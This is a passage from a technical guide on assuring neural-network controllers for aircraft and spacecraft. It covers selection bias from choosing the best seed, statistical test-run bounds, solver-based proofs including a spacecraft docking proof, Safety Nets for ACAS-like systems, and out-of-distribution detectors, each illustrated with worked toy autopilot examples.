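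In practice, networks differ in their true errors, so the one with the lowest measured error usually is somewhat better than the rest. If the true errors also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, the lowest measured error among ten networks averages about 0.78 degrees, while that network's true error averages 0.89 degrees. Half of its apparent gain is therefore due to luck.

A pass-or-fail test has the same problem. If an inadequate network has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who tries ten of them has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that passes. A reviewer who sees only that network and its certificate cannot know about the other nine.

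The same selection can happen within a single run. The training library that Cyranka and colleagues used saves the version of the controller with the best return during training, so the controller from one seed may already have been chosen from many versions. Developers should disclose every seed and saved version they considered, including abandoned runs, and the rule they used to choose. They should also test the chosen network on new conditions that played no part in the choice, and report that result even if it is worse.

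## Verifying the trained controller within its operating domain

Once a developer has chosen a network and fixed its weights, the reviewer needs evidence that it will control the vehicle acceptably throughout the operating domain, including the many states that have not been tested. There are three kinds of evidence, and they rest on different assumptions.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it assumes |
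|---|---|---|
| Simulation and flight test | How the controller behaved in the conditions tried | Other conditions are similar; any simulator is accurate |
| Statistical bound | An upper limit on the failure rate, with a stated confidence | The runs are independent and come from operating conditions |
| Formal proof | A stated property holds for every state in a stated region | The model of the vehicle is accurate, and the property is the one that matters |

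None of this evidence carries over to a retrained network.

### Simulation and flight tests

Most developers rely on Monte Carlo simulation, flying the controller many times in a simulator with random starting states, winds and faults. *On the stability analysis of optimal state feedbacks* (Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou, 2018) observes that this approach gives up any formal guarantee. Simulation is still the cheapest way to find faults, and it can include failures that nobody would try in a real aircraft. It works best as the first step in a sequence like Jacklin's, which ends with tests on the aircraft itself.

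Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, set out such a sequence for a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard 10-centimetre units. Their network does not steer the satellite directly. It chooses between drifting, turning the solar panels to the Sun and unloading momentum from the reaction wheels (the spinning wheels that turn the satellite). There are six stages:

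1. Train and test the network on a digital twin, a simulation with this satellite's mass, solar panels, wheels, power use and orbit.
2. Sample the network's inputs systematically and compare its choices with what operators would expect.
3. Run it on an engineering model on the ground.
4. Run it on the satellite in orbit, with no authority to issue commands.
5. Let it recommend actions for people to approve.
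6. Let it act alone, within types of action that people have approved in advance.

Whitney and Melville demonstrated the first four and left the others for future work. At the sampling stage, they plotted battery charge against wheel speed and coloured each point by the action chosen, so an operator can see whether a nearly empty battery leads to charging. Each plot shows only two inputs, with the rest set to representative values.

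The trial in orbit can reveal telemetry in the wrong units or a program that doesn't run on the satellite's computer, but it can't test stability because the network's outputs don't affect what happens next. The toy autopilot with a gain of 2.5, which makes the aircraft swing further out at every reading, would look fairly harmless in such a trial. With the proven autopilot flying at a gain of 0.5, the pitch errors are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 degrees. The network under trial would propose corrections of 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 degrees, always in the right direction and shrinking towards zero. A reviewer who compared these with the commands actually sent would notice that they were five times too large, but only a closed-loop test would show the aircraft diverging.

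### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a controller fails on a fraction p of runs and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for bad seeds. If p is 0.001, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is still 37%, so 1,000 clean runs are weak evidence that p is any lower. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 0.001, a developer needs so many runs that a controller with p = 0.001 would get through them all at most 5% of the time:

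0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The developer therefore needs 2,995 runs without a failure. For other small values of p, the number is roughly 3 ÷ p. The 95% means that a controller that is too unreliable would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that this particular controller has a 95% chance of being reliable enough.

If a controller fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives 10⁻⁹ per hour as the limit for a safety-critical function such as flight control. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller meets this limit would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that long. A thousand processors, each simulating flight at 1,000 times real speed, would need about four months,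 but the result would then depend on how accurately the simulator models events that happen once in a billion hours.

A test plan can allow one failure, but it then needs about 4,740 runs to support the same limit of 1 in 1,000. The developer has to choose the plan before testing starts, because extending a test after a failure changes the confidence.

The runs also have to cover operating conditions in the proportions expected in service, because p is an average over the conditions tested. Suppose strong gusts occur in 1% of test runs but 5% of real flights. If every failure happens in gusts, the failure rate in service is five times the rate in the test, so 2,995 clean runs support an upper limit of 5 in 1,000 for service rather than 1 in 1,000. About 30 of those runs include gusts, and 30 clean runs support an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate in gusts. If the test leaves out a condition,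 it provides no limit for that condition.

Repeating a run from the same starting state adds no evidence if the simulator is deterministic. A team that flies 100 different starting states 30 times each without a failure has 3,000 results but only 100 independent runs, which support an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate.

After retraining, the count of clean runs restarts from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different controller. Suppose a developer meets a failure on run 2,001, retrains the network and then flies 995 clean runs. Only those 995 runs count for the new network, and they support an upper limit of about 3 in 1,000 on its failure rate. Repeating the failed run is a sensible check on the repair, but it doesn't count as a random run because the developer chose it. Testing retrained versions until one passes introduces the same bias as submitting only the best seed.

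### Using near misses as well as failures

A count of failures does not measure how close the other runs came to failing. Levy and Perl recommend a method called RoMA, which randomly perturbs an input many times and records the highest score the network gave to any wrong answer each time. It fits a normal distribution to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and uses it to calculate the probability that a score passes the point of failure.

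This needs far fewer samples, but the estimate depends more on the shape of the curve. In a normal distribution, one value in a billion lies more than about six standard deviations above the mean. On average, 3,000 samples contain fewer than one value more than 3.5 standard deviations above it. The estimate of rare failures therefore depends on a part of the curve where there are no data. Levy and Perl include a test for normality and admit that the scores do not always pass it.

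They also compared RoMA with a slow exact method on networks from ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. These networks have only about 300 neurons, so the exact method could calculate their true failure probabilities. RoMA came within 1% of them in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. This is good evidence that RoMA is accurate for moderate failure rates. But if the 1% means percentage points, the margin is ten million times as large as a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

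Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If engineers fly 999 runs and a new run comes from the same conditions, the chance that the new one is worse than all the others is at most 1 in 1,000. This takes fewer runs than the 2,995 above because the guarantee is weaker. The 1 in 1,000 figure is an average over all the sets of 999 runs that might have occurred, so the chance may be higher for the set the engineers actually flew. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to check a network that steers a simulated car along a planned path while avoiding forbidden areas.

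### How a solver proves a property

A solver is a program that searches for an input that breaks the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region, including those no test would have covered.

Muraro (2025), in *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, explains the method with a network that has one input x and two neurons. Both neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on their sum if it is positive and output zero otherwise. The network computes

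y = 2 − max(0, 8 + 2x) + 5 × max(0, −7 − 3x)

The property to prove is that y is never positive when x is zero or negative. The solver adds the opposite of the property (x ≤ 0 and y > 0) to the network's equations and looks for a solution. It can find x = −3, which gives y = 10, so the property is false.

The search is possible because each neuron is either active or inactive, and the network is a plain linear formula once the solver has fixed these states. Two neurons give four cases:

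| Neuron with 8 + 2x | Neuron with −7 − 3x | Values of x | Output y | Can y be positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | −4 to −2.33 | −41 − 17x | yes, if x is below −2.41 |
| active | inactive | −2.33 to 0 | −6 − 2x | no |
| inactive | active | below −4 | −33 − 15x | yes, always |
| inactive | inactive | none | 2 | no, because the case can't occur |

A narrower property is true. If x lies between −2 and 0, the sum 8 + 2x lies between 4 and 8, and −7 − 3x lies between −7 and −1. The first neuron is therefore always active and the second always inactive, which leaves one case, in which y is at most −2. Practical solvers use such bounds to eliminate as many cases as they can before splitting.

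The problem can be hard because there are so many cases. With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Bounds usually eliminate almost all of them, but no known method does so quickly for every network. Neurons can act as logic gates. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, max(0, a + b − 1) is an AND gate because it equals 1 only when both inputs are 1. A network can therefore encode any puzzle made of logical conditions, so a fast method for verifying every network would also solve any such puzzle quickly. The problem is NP-complete, and the running time of every known general method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons.

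ACAS Xu was the first well-known application. Its original form is a huge table of scores for possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left", and researchers trained networks to replace the table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that Reluplex was the first solver of its kind designed for deep networks, and that its developers used it to prove ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. A typical property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching.

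A failed proof is useful too, because the solver returns the input that broke the property. Muraro changes the output for that input just enough to satisfy the property, adds the corrected example to the training data, retrains the network and runs the solver again. In the small example, the input −3 would get the target 0 instead of 10. He applied this loop to HorizontalCAS, an open-source system of 40 networks modelled on ACAS Xu. One of its networks already satisfied four of the properties he checked, while two others required retraining. The loop may never end. Each round can also break a property that the previous network satisfied, so the final network needs a new proof of every property.

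Proofs of this kind cover one decision at a time. For the toy autopilot, a solver could prove that the command always pushes the nose towards the target. This is also true with a gain of 2.5, even though the aircraft then swings out of control. To prove stability, the solver's problem must also include the aircraft's motion.

### A proof about spacecraft docking

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), Mandal, Newell and colleagues verified a neural network together with the spacecraft it controls. In their two-dimensional model, a 12-kilogram spacecraft has to dock with another. The state is its position relative to the target (x, y) and its velocity (vₓ, vᵧ). The network, trained by reinforcement learning, sets two thrust forces at each time step.

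The obvious thing to prove is that the distance to the target always decreases, but that is false. A spacecraft that starts out drifting away has to brake before it can return. The team therefore chose a weaker property. From any state, after some number of steps k, at least one of these is true:

|x′| + |y′| < |x| + |y| − ε

|vₓ′| + |vᵧ′| < |vₓ| + |vᵧ| − ε

The primes mark the values after k steps, and ε is a small positive number. In words, the spacecraft has come closer or slowed down. The sums of absolute values replace true distance and speed, which involve square roots that the solver can't handle directly.

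If the property holds, the spacecraft must eventually move towards the target. As long as it comes no closer, the sum of its speeds has to keep falling by more than ε, and that sum can't be negative. If the sum starts at 0.4 metres per second and ε is 0.01, it can fall by that much fewer than 40 times.

The proof uses k-induction. Ordinary induction shows that a property carries over from one step to the next, whereas k-induction covers k steps at once, which helps when progress takes several steps to appear. The team linked k copies of the network and the equations of motion, so that the state after one step became the input to the next. The solver, Marabou, then searched for a starting state from which neither sum had fallen enough after k steps. If it found one, the team increased k and repeated the search.

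This approach failed on the original network. The network had two layers of 256 neurons, which made verification slow, and in many regions the solver found counterexamples for every k the team tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft started about 0.7 metres from the target, almost at rest, and moved steadily away for many steps before turning back. This violated the property, although the spacecraft might still have docked eventually.

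Mandal and colleagues therefore trained a new network with verification in mind:

- They cut each layer from 256 neurons to 20 and replaced the smooth neurons with ReLUs.
- They rewarded the network for reducing |x| + |y|, the same measure of distance as in the property.
- They started the training flights within 5 metres of the target instead of 150, and halved the distance that counted as docking to 0.25 metres.
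- They removed the current speed and the speed limit from the network's inputs.

The new network has 40 neurons in its two layers. Looking 12 steps ahead therefore involves 480 neurons, compared with 6,144 for the original.

The proof covers positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second in each direction. The team divided this region into 25 parts and split them further where the solver timed out, for a total of 71. The solver proved the property in all of them, with k between 1 and 12 and a median of 3. The fastest check took 0.02 seconds and the slowest 72 minutes. The median time was 1.76 seconds and the mean 194 seconds, so the successful checks took less than four hours in total. Parts close to the target were the hardest to verify. Training flights began within 5 metres of the target, so a proof can cover states that training may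 rarely have visited.

These results do not prove that the spacecraft docks. Mandal and colleagues would also have to show that once the spacecraft is moving towards the target, it keeps getting closer by at least ε within some number of steps. They left this for future work. Without this property, the distance could shrink from 10 metres to 9.5, 9.25, 9.125 and so on, without ever falling below 9. The argument also holds only if the spacecraft stays in the region that the solver checked. The proof doesn't cover the speed limit, which is 0.2 metres per second at the target and rises slightly with distance.

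The same group had more complete results with another method, in which a second network acts as a certificate. This network computes a number V for each state. The solver must prove that V is low in all starting states, high in all unsafe states, and falls by at least ε at every step until the spacecraft reaches its goal. Since V starts low and only falls, the spacecraft can't enter an unsafe state. V also has a lower bound, so it can't keep falling forever, and the spacecraft must eventually reach the goal. For example, if V starts at no more than 1 and can't go below 0, an ε of 0.01 allows at most 100 steps. Mandal and colleagues report that, for the docking problem, such certificates proved both that the spacecraft reaches its goal and that it stays safe.

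Other attempts failed. In one, the team divided the states into cells and used the solver to find which cells the spacecraft could reach from each cell in one step. To prove that the spacecraft would arrive, they had to show that no path through the cells formed a loop. They kept finding loops, even after dividing the cells further. A loop need not correspond to a real flight, because the states in cell B that the spacecraft can reach from cell A may not be the ones that lead back to A.

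Four state variables are few for an aircraft, whose rigid-body motion alone takes 12. Methods for calculating every state a neural-controlled vehicle can reach have improved, and some now handle nonlinear vehicles. But Xu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these methods remained of limited use for systems with many variables or long flights. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of tools for collision avoidance that found none could both settle every case and scale to large problems. A reviewer should therefore expect closed-loop proofs to cover small networks and simplified vehicle models, and should ask what the simplification left out.

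### Safety Nets: a network with a table of its errors

If the correct output is known at every point of a finite grid, engineers can check the network at each point without a solver. A Safety Net combines the network with a table that lists the points where the network is wrong and stores the correct output for each. In operation, the software rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and uses the stored output if that point is in the table, or the network's output if it isn't. The combined system therefore matches the original data at every grid point.

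Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for HorizontalCAS and its vertical counterpart, VerticalCAS. The practical motive is to save memory, since a table-based ACAS X would need at least 4 GiB and they put the memory of a recent flight management computer at 512 MB.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
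| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the error table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

On a workstation processor, each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond, far below the one second between updates.

The team trained and tested the networks on the same data. This is acceptable here because the data contain every grid point and the network only has to reproduce them, though it would be a serious fault in most studies. A poorly trained network is as safe as a good one at those points, since it only needs a larger table. After retraining, engineers can repeat the check and build a new table.

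The memory saving is less impressive than the comparison with 4 GiB suggests, because both systems are much reduced versions of ACAS X. HorizontalCAS, for example, fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Its 40 networks cover about 2.2 million grid points, so a plain array storing the correct advisory for each point in one byte would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the Safety Net. For VerticalCAS, the array would take about 35 MiB, compared with 223 MiB for the Safety Net. The team estimates that more compact storage would shrink the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MiB, making it smaller than the array. The team also estimates that the full systems have up to four orders of magnitude more states. A network's advantage might be larger there, but the study doesn't establish this.

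The guarantee also covers only the grid points. HorizontalCAS has 41 values for the intruder's heading over a full circle. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can change the heading by up to 4.5 degrees. The original tables interpolate between grid points, so the two systems can give different advice between them. An earlier Safety Net used solvers to check whole boxes between grid points, but only for encounters with constant speeds and one fixed time to closest approach.

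The method's greatest limitation for controllers in general is that the correct outputs must already be known. It suits a network that compresses a table or imitates a known controller with few inputs. It doesn't help with the docking network, which was trained by reinforcement learning and has no table of correct thrusts. If the original table contains a mistake, the Safety Net will reproduce it exactly.

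### Comparison with a trusted closed loop

The teacher that an imitation-trained network learns from may already have a sound safety case for its closed loop. If engineers can show that the vehicle under the network stays close to the vehicle under the teacher, some of that case carries over. Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2023) calculate a limit on the difference in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*.

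Both vehicles start in the same state, so the difference between them is zero at first. The difference between their commands then has two parts:

command difference = (network at actual state − network at reference state) + (network at reference state − teacher at reference state)

The network's steepest slopes limit the first bracket, and its imitation error is the second. A further term accounts for how the real vehicle differs from the linear reference model. The analysis describes these effects with integral quadratic constraints, which are inequalities that limit one signal in terms of another over time, and then searches for the smallest γ for which it can prove

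size of (y − r) ≤ γ × √(size of y² + size of r²)

Here y is the output under the network, r is the reference output, and the "size" of a signal is the square root of the sum of its squared values over the whole run. The size of y − r is therefore less than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the size of r.

For a simulated robot arm with one joint, γ was 0.057, which limits the difference to 12% of the reference. In the two simulations Zenati and colleagues show, the ratio that γ limits reached about 0.045 and 0.051, so the bound held and was fairly tight. The bound depends on limits that the team read from plots, such as an imitation error of at most 0.2 for joint angles within 90 degrees of zero. The result does not apply outside that range.

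They also analysed a simulated Mars landing that used guidance from the Apollo programme. The network had three layers of 40 neurons, and the limits were between 10% and 20% for position and between 1% and 2.5% for velocity. They plot two descents, one labelled a failed landing, yet they report that its outputs stayed within the limits.

The 15.8% limit on altitude error applies to a total over the run, so it doesn't ensure accuracy at touchdown. Suppose the reference altitude falls steadily from 6,000 metres to zero in 60 seconds. The limit then allows an error of about 550 metres throughout the descent, or about 1,340 metres if the whole error occurs in the last ten seconds. Zenati and colleagues also derive a limit on the largest error at any moment, which would be more useful here, but their software couldn't calculate it. A reviewer should ask for that limit and compare it with what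 the landing can tolerate.

A loop can also fail because its commands arrive late. With a gain of 1, the toy autopilot removes the whole pitch error in one reading. If each command uses the previous reading instead of the current one, the errors run 2, 2, 0, −2, −2, 0 and then repeat. For conventional controllers, engineers calculate the longest delay that leaves the loop stable. Izzo and colleagues did the same in a 2018 study of 27 networks that controlled a simplified quadcopter. They calculated how each network's commands change with small movements around the hovering position, then increased the delay until the loop became unstable.

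The longest tolerable delay ranged from 0.022 to 0.140 seconds. At 50 readings a second, 0.022 seconds is barely longer than the interval between readings. The three networks with a single hidden layer imitated their teacher least accurately but tolerated the longest delays, so accuracy did not predict how much delay a network could tolerate. These results apply only near hover.

### The objection that the proof concerns a model

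Engineers who distrust formal proof often point out, correctly, that it applies to equations rather than to an aircraft, and only to the property someone chose to specify. The docking equations are a linear approximation, and the simulated spacecraft has no sensor noise, fuel slosh or stuck thrusters.

Simulation has the same weakness, however, because it also tests the controller on a model of the aircraft. Even three billion simulated hours cover only the states that came up in them. Flight tests use the real aircraft, but they can cover only a small part of the domain. The practical answer is to prove the property for a range of models and check that range against flight data, as with a varied training simulator.

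In the toy loop with a gain of 0.5, each reading multiplies the pitch error by 1 − 0.5b, where b is how many degrees the nose moves for one degree of elevator. The error shrinks for every b between 0.5 and 1.5. Measuring b in flight at several speeds and loadings takes hours rather than billions of hours. If a mechanic connects the elevator the wrong way round, b is −1 and the error grows by half at every reading, even if the proof is valid for the intended aircraft. The reviewer should ask for a list of the assumptions behind each proof, the flight data that support them, and the monitor or procedure that would detect a violated assumption in service.

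Solvers usually treat the weights as exact numbers, but the flight computer rounds them and every result it calculates. The proof should therefore use the rounded weights from the flight computer and leave a margin larger than the rounding errors.

A proof covers only the properties that someone has specified. For example, the docking proof would still hold for a controller that wasted most of its propellant while approaching the target. Properties should therefore come from the hazard analysis, with at least one for each way the controller could contribute to an accident. If a hazard is too vague to express as a formula, such as motion that makes the crew ill, testing is the only evidence available.

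## Testing and detecting behaviour outside the training distribution

A proof or a series of successful test runs covers only the conditions that someone specified. An aircraft will eventually meet other conditions, so the reviewer needs evidence of how the controller behaves in them and whether a monitor could recognise them in time.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar condition

Out-of-distribution conditions differ in what a test has to change and in what a monitor could observe.

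| Condition | Example for the pitch autopilot | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An input outside the operating domain | A pitch error of 40 degrees when the domain ends at 15 | A range check on one variable |
| An untrained gap inside the domain | Flaps down, when every training example has flaps up | A comparison with the training data |
| An unfamiliar combination of familiar values | High airspeed with a high angle of attack, each common on its own | A check on several variables together |
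| A change in the vehicle | A pitch error of 2 degrees after damage has weakened the elevator | The aircraft's response to the command |

If the training data has a gap inside the domain or lacks a combination of conditions that can occur there, the controller needs more training data, and a bad command there is still a failure even if the system gives a warning. More data alone can't prepare the controller for a damaged elevator if the controller's inputs look the same before and after the damage. It also needs recent commands and readings as inputs, from which it could infer that the elevator has become weaker.

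### How small errors lead out of the training data

In flight, a network's commands affect the inputs it receives next. Tests on recorded flights omit this effect because another controller's commands produced the inputs. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark of detectors for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) give this effect as the reason that methods designed for separate images don't transfer directly to control.

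Take the unstable version of the toy aircraft, whose pitch error grows by 20% at each reading if nothing corrects it. This time the teacher is gentler, with a gain of 0.25, so 95% of the error remains after each reading. All the training examples have errors of 1 degree or less. The network learns the teacher's commands with a small offset:

command = 0.25 × error − 0.06

next error = 1.2 × error − command = 0.95 × error + 0.06

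A test on the recorded data would show that the command is never wrong by more than 0.06 degrees. But the aircraft doesn't settle on its target. The aircraft's error starts at zero, grows to 0.06 degrees, then 0.117, and keeps growing until it passes 1 degree at the 35th reading. By then the controller has left its training data without any gust or failure.

The error from here depends on how the network extrapolates. If it continues the same straight line, the error settles at 1.2 degrees. If its command levels off at 0.19 degrees, the value it reaches at an error of 1 degree, the elevator can no longer hold the nose. The error reaches about 1.3 degrees after ten more readings, 2.9 after twenty and 13 after thirty.

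One remedy is to fly the partly trained network in a simulator, get the correct command from the teacher for every state the network reaches, and add those examples to the training set.

### What networks do beyond their data

A ReLU neuron outputs either its summed input or zero, so a network of them consists of finitely many linear pieces. Along any ray (a straight line out from the origin), the network eventually enters its last piece and stays linear. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent quickly approaches a straight line once the ray leaves the training range, and in the paper's examples this happens almost immediately. Outside its training data, such a network can therefore match only targets that are nearly linear along those rays. It extrapolates linear targets well, so a constant gain is an easy case.

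The tanh neuron levels off instead. Its output is 0.76 for an input of 1, 0.96 for 2 and 0.995 for 3, and it never exceeds 1. Once every neuron in a layer is close to its limit, the network's command hardly changes however extreme the input becomes. The command stays bounded, but it may be far from the correct one.

Suppose a network sets the autopilot's gain according to airspeed. The elevator's effect grows with the square of the airspeed, so the ideal gain is 1 at 100 knots, 0.44 at 150 and 0.25 at 200. Two networks learn the ideal gain perfectly from 100 to 150 knots. Above 150 knots, one network's gain continues in a straight line with the slope it had at 150, and the other's stays at 0.44. The table gives the factor by which the autopilot multiplies the pitch error at each reading. The error shrinks if the factor is between −1 and 1.

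| Airspeed | Ideal gain | Gain on the straight line | Factor | Gain that levels off | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 knots | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.44 | −0.78 |
| 225 knots | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.44 | −1.25 |
| 250 knots | 0.16 | −0.15 | 1.93 | 0.44 | −1.78 |

Both networks control the aircraft at 200 knots but lose control of it at 250. At that speed, the network whose gain follows a straight line pushes the nose the wrong way because its gain has changed sign, while the network with constant gain over-corrects. Neither extrapolation is based on the physics of the elevator, so a correct command outside the training range would be a coincidence.

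A single neuron's behaviour can also be a poor guide to how the whole network behaves outside its training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a network of GELUs, which are smoothed ReLUs, whose output grew on both sides of its data. A single GELU grows linearly for large positive inputs but approaches zero for large negative ones. Reviewers should ask for plots of the actual network's commands well past the training range rather than accept an argument based on the type of neuron.

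### Tests beyond the training conditions

In the simplest stress test, the developer moves one variable past its limit in steps until the controller fails. The developer should report where it fails as well as whether it passed, since both networks in the table would have passed a single test at 200 knots. The pass criteria also have to change at the edge of the domain. The controller has to meet its normal requirements inside the domain, but outside it the developer might promise only that commands stay bounded and that a monitor raises an alarm.

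Testing faults one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Return to the stable toy aircraft and a gain of 0.5. If the elevator becomes 2.5 times as effective, each reading multiplies the error by 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, and the error soon vanishes. If instead every command arrives one reading late, the errors run 2, 2, 1, 0, −0.5, −0.5, −0.25 and die away too. With both faults together, they run

2, 2, −0.5, −3, −2.4, 1.4, 4.3

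and keep growing. Ten possible faults make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, before anyone chooses how severe each fault is. The hazard analysis should decide which combinations come first, such as those with a common cause. An electrical fault might slow a computer and an actuator at the same time.

Changes to the vehicle should have separate tests, in which the simulator alters the mass, the balance or the strength of the controls without directly altering the network's inputs. These tests show how much damage the controller tolerates before the damage is detected.

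A search can find weak spots that a fixed list of test cases misses. He and Schumann (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Unmanned Aerospace Systems with Neural Network Components*, studied a system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera on the wing, and a conventional controller steers the front wheel. They used a flight simulator to build a statistical model of how the largest deviation from the centreline during a run depends on the starting position and heading. They then used the model to estimate the boundary of the starting conditions that keep the aircraft within 40 feet of the centreline. With a stricter limit, only runs that began nearly centred and nearly aligned with the runway succeeded.

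The boundary between passing and failing conditions is more useful than a count of passes because it shows how close normal operations come to failure. We can't estimate a failure rate from it, because the search chooses its starting points deliberately. An unsuccessful search also doesn't prove that no failure exists. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop organised with US National Science Foundation researchers, lists the lack of adequate coverage measures as a weakness of testing.

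### How far the orbit-raising tests went

When developers report good results "outside the training region", the reviewer has to find out how far outside. Li, Topputo and Baoyin (2019), in *Autonomous Time-Optimal Many-Revolution Orbit Raising for Electric Propulsion GEO Satellites*, trained networks to steer a 1,000-kilogram satellite into geostationary orbit. Electric thrusters are efficient but weak, and the longest of the four transfers takes 247 days and 1,646 turns around the Earth, so small steering errors have a long time to build up.

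The team calculated 1,000 optimal transfers for each case and took 1,000 points from each as training examples. The transfers began from slightly different orbits, within 100 metres and 0.1 metres per second of a nominal start. In simulation, the trained networks then flew 100 transfers in each of four tests:

- starts inside the training region
- starts outside it, at up to 1.2 times the maximum deviations
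- an unknown force of random direction, equal to 1% of gravity
- random errors in thrust direction, with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees

The table gives the average distance from the target orbit at the end, expressed as the change in speed (in metres per second) that the satellite would still need to reach it.

| Transfer | Inside | Outside | Unknown force | Thrust direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
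| From low orbit, 1 N thrust | 0.45 | 0.87 | 1.05 | 2.58 |
| From low orbit, 0.2 N thrust | 0.67 | 1.95 | 1.41 | 2.59 |
| From an elliptical orbit, 1 N thrust | 3.99 | 4.86 | 4.16 | 6.33 |
| From an elliptical orbit, 0.2 N thrust | 1.37 | 2.99 | 4.02 | 3.15 |

These errors are small compared with the total speed change of about 4,700 metres per second that a transfer from low orbit requires. Even 2.59 metres per second is less than 0.06% of that total. The networks learned to steer through a long manoeuvre and correct for moderate disturbances.

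The results are weak evidence about extrapolation because the "outside" starts lie at most 20 metres and 0.02 metres per second beyond the training region. For comparison, the starting orbit has a radius of 6,671 kilometres, and a satellite in low orbit covers 20 metres in less than three milliseconds. Even so, the average final error was 1.2 to 2.9 times as large as for inside starts across the four cases. Li and colleagues report averages but not the worst results, so one bad transfer in a hundred could be hard to see.

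In low orbit, the unknown force, at 1% of gravity, would accelerate the satellite by about 0.09 metres per second squared, but the stronger thruster can produce only 0.001. If the unknown force were steady, it would overwhelm the controls, so the satellite can only have reached its target because the random pushes largely cancelled. Random errors in thrust direction can also cancel over many months, but a thruster mounted half a degree out of line has the same error throughout. A harder test would include such a fixed misalignment, a thruster that has lost a tenth of its force, and a week without any thrust.

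### How detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector computes a score from the controller's inputs, and often its commands, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The main types differ in what counts as normal.

A distance detector measures how far an input lies from the average of the training data. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how variables move together. For two variables x and y, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation ρ,

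distance² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

In level flight, a faster aircraft needs a lower angle of attack. If the correlation between the two is −0.9, an aircraft whose speed is one standard deviation above average and whose angle of attack is one below has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.05 from the mean. If both are one standard deviation above average, the squared distance is 20. A range check would pass both cases. However, the Mahalanobis distance assumes that the data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud, so it gives the lowest scores to points near the middle of the cloud even if there are no data there.

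Density detectors can find such holes. Much like the method for deriving an operating domain from records, they place a small bump on every training example. They raise an alarm where the combined height of the bumps is low. They need more data and computation as the number of variables grows.

Reconstruction detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Suppose two airspeed sensors always agree in training, and the autoencoder learns to store their average. If they read 100 and 120 knots, it reconstructs both as 110, and the error of 10 knots on each reveals the fault. If both read 900 knots, it reconstructs both perfectly. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce some impossible inputs without error.

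Ensemble detectors run several networks trained from different random seeds and measure how much their outputs disagree. The two autopilot networks trained only in cruise can serve as an example. For a pitch error of 2 degrees with flaps up, both command 1 degree. With flaps down, one commands 1.2 degrees and the other −0.4, and this disagreement reveals that the training data did not cover landing. But if the training method also penalises large weights, both flap weights shrink to zero. Both networks then have a gain of 0.5, which is still wrong for landing, and the detector misses the error because they agree.

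All these methods can work from the current input alone. A transition detector also uses the command and the next reading. It learns to predict how the vehicle responds and raises an alarm if the actual response differs, so it is the natural choice for detecting a damaged elevator.

A network's confidence is a poor substitute for any of them. *Exactness at Inference* cites an earlier proof that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data, because the last linear piece continues forever.

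### Results from a landing system

The landing system that Balduzzi and colleagues tested for the FAA includes several kinds of detector. Ordinary code first checks whether the aircraft's rough position is within the permitted approach region and checks image properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness. One network then finds the runway, and the system passes a small cut-out of the image to an ensemble of four networks that measures the runway's shape. The detector's score combines the four networks' disagreement with the uncertainty each predicts for its own answer.

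The team tested this score on cut-outs that the first network had mistaken for runways during flights. At the threshold they chose, recall was 96.4% and precision 98.6%. Both figures appear to treat a familiar image as the positive case, because recall rises with the alarm threshold. If so, the detector accepted 96.4% of the real runways, and 98.6% of the images it accepted showed a runway. At a higher threshold, it accepted 99.1% of the real runways, but only 87.6% of the images it accepted showed one.

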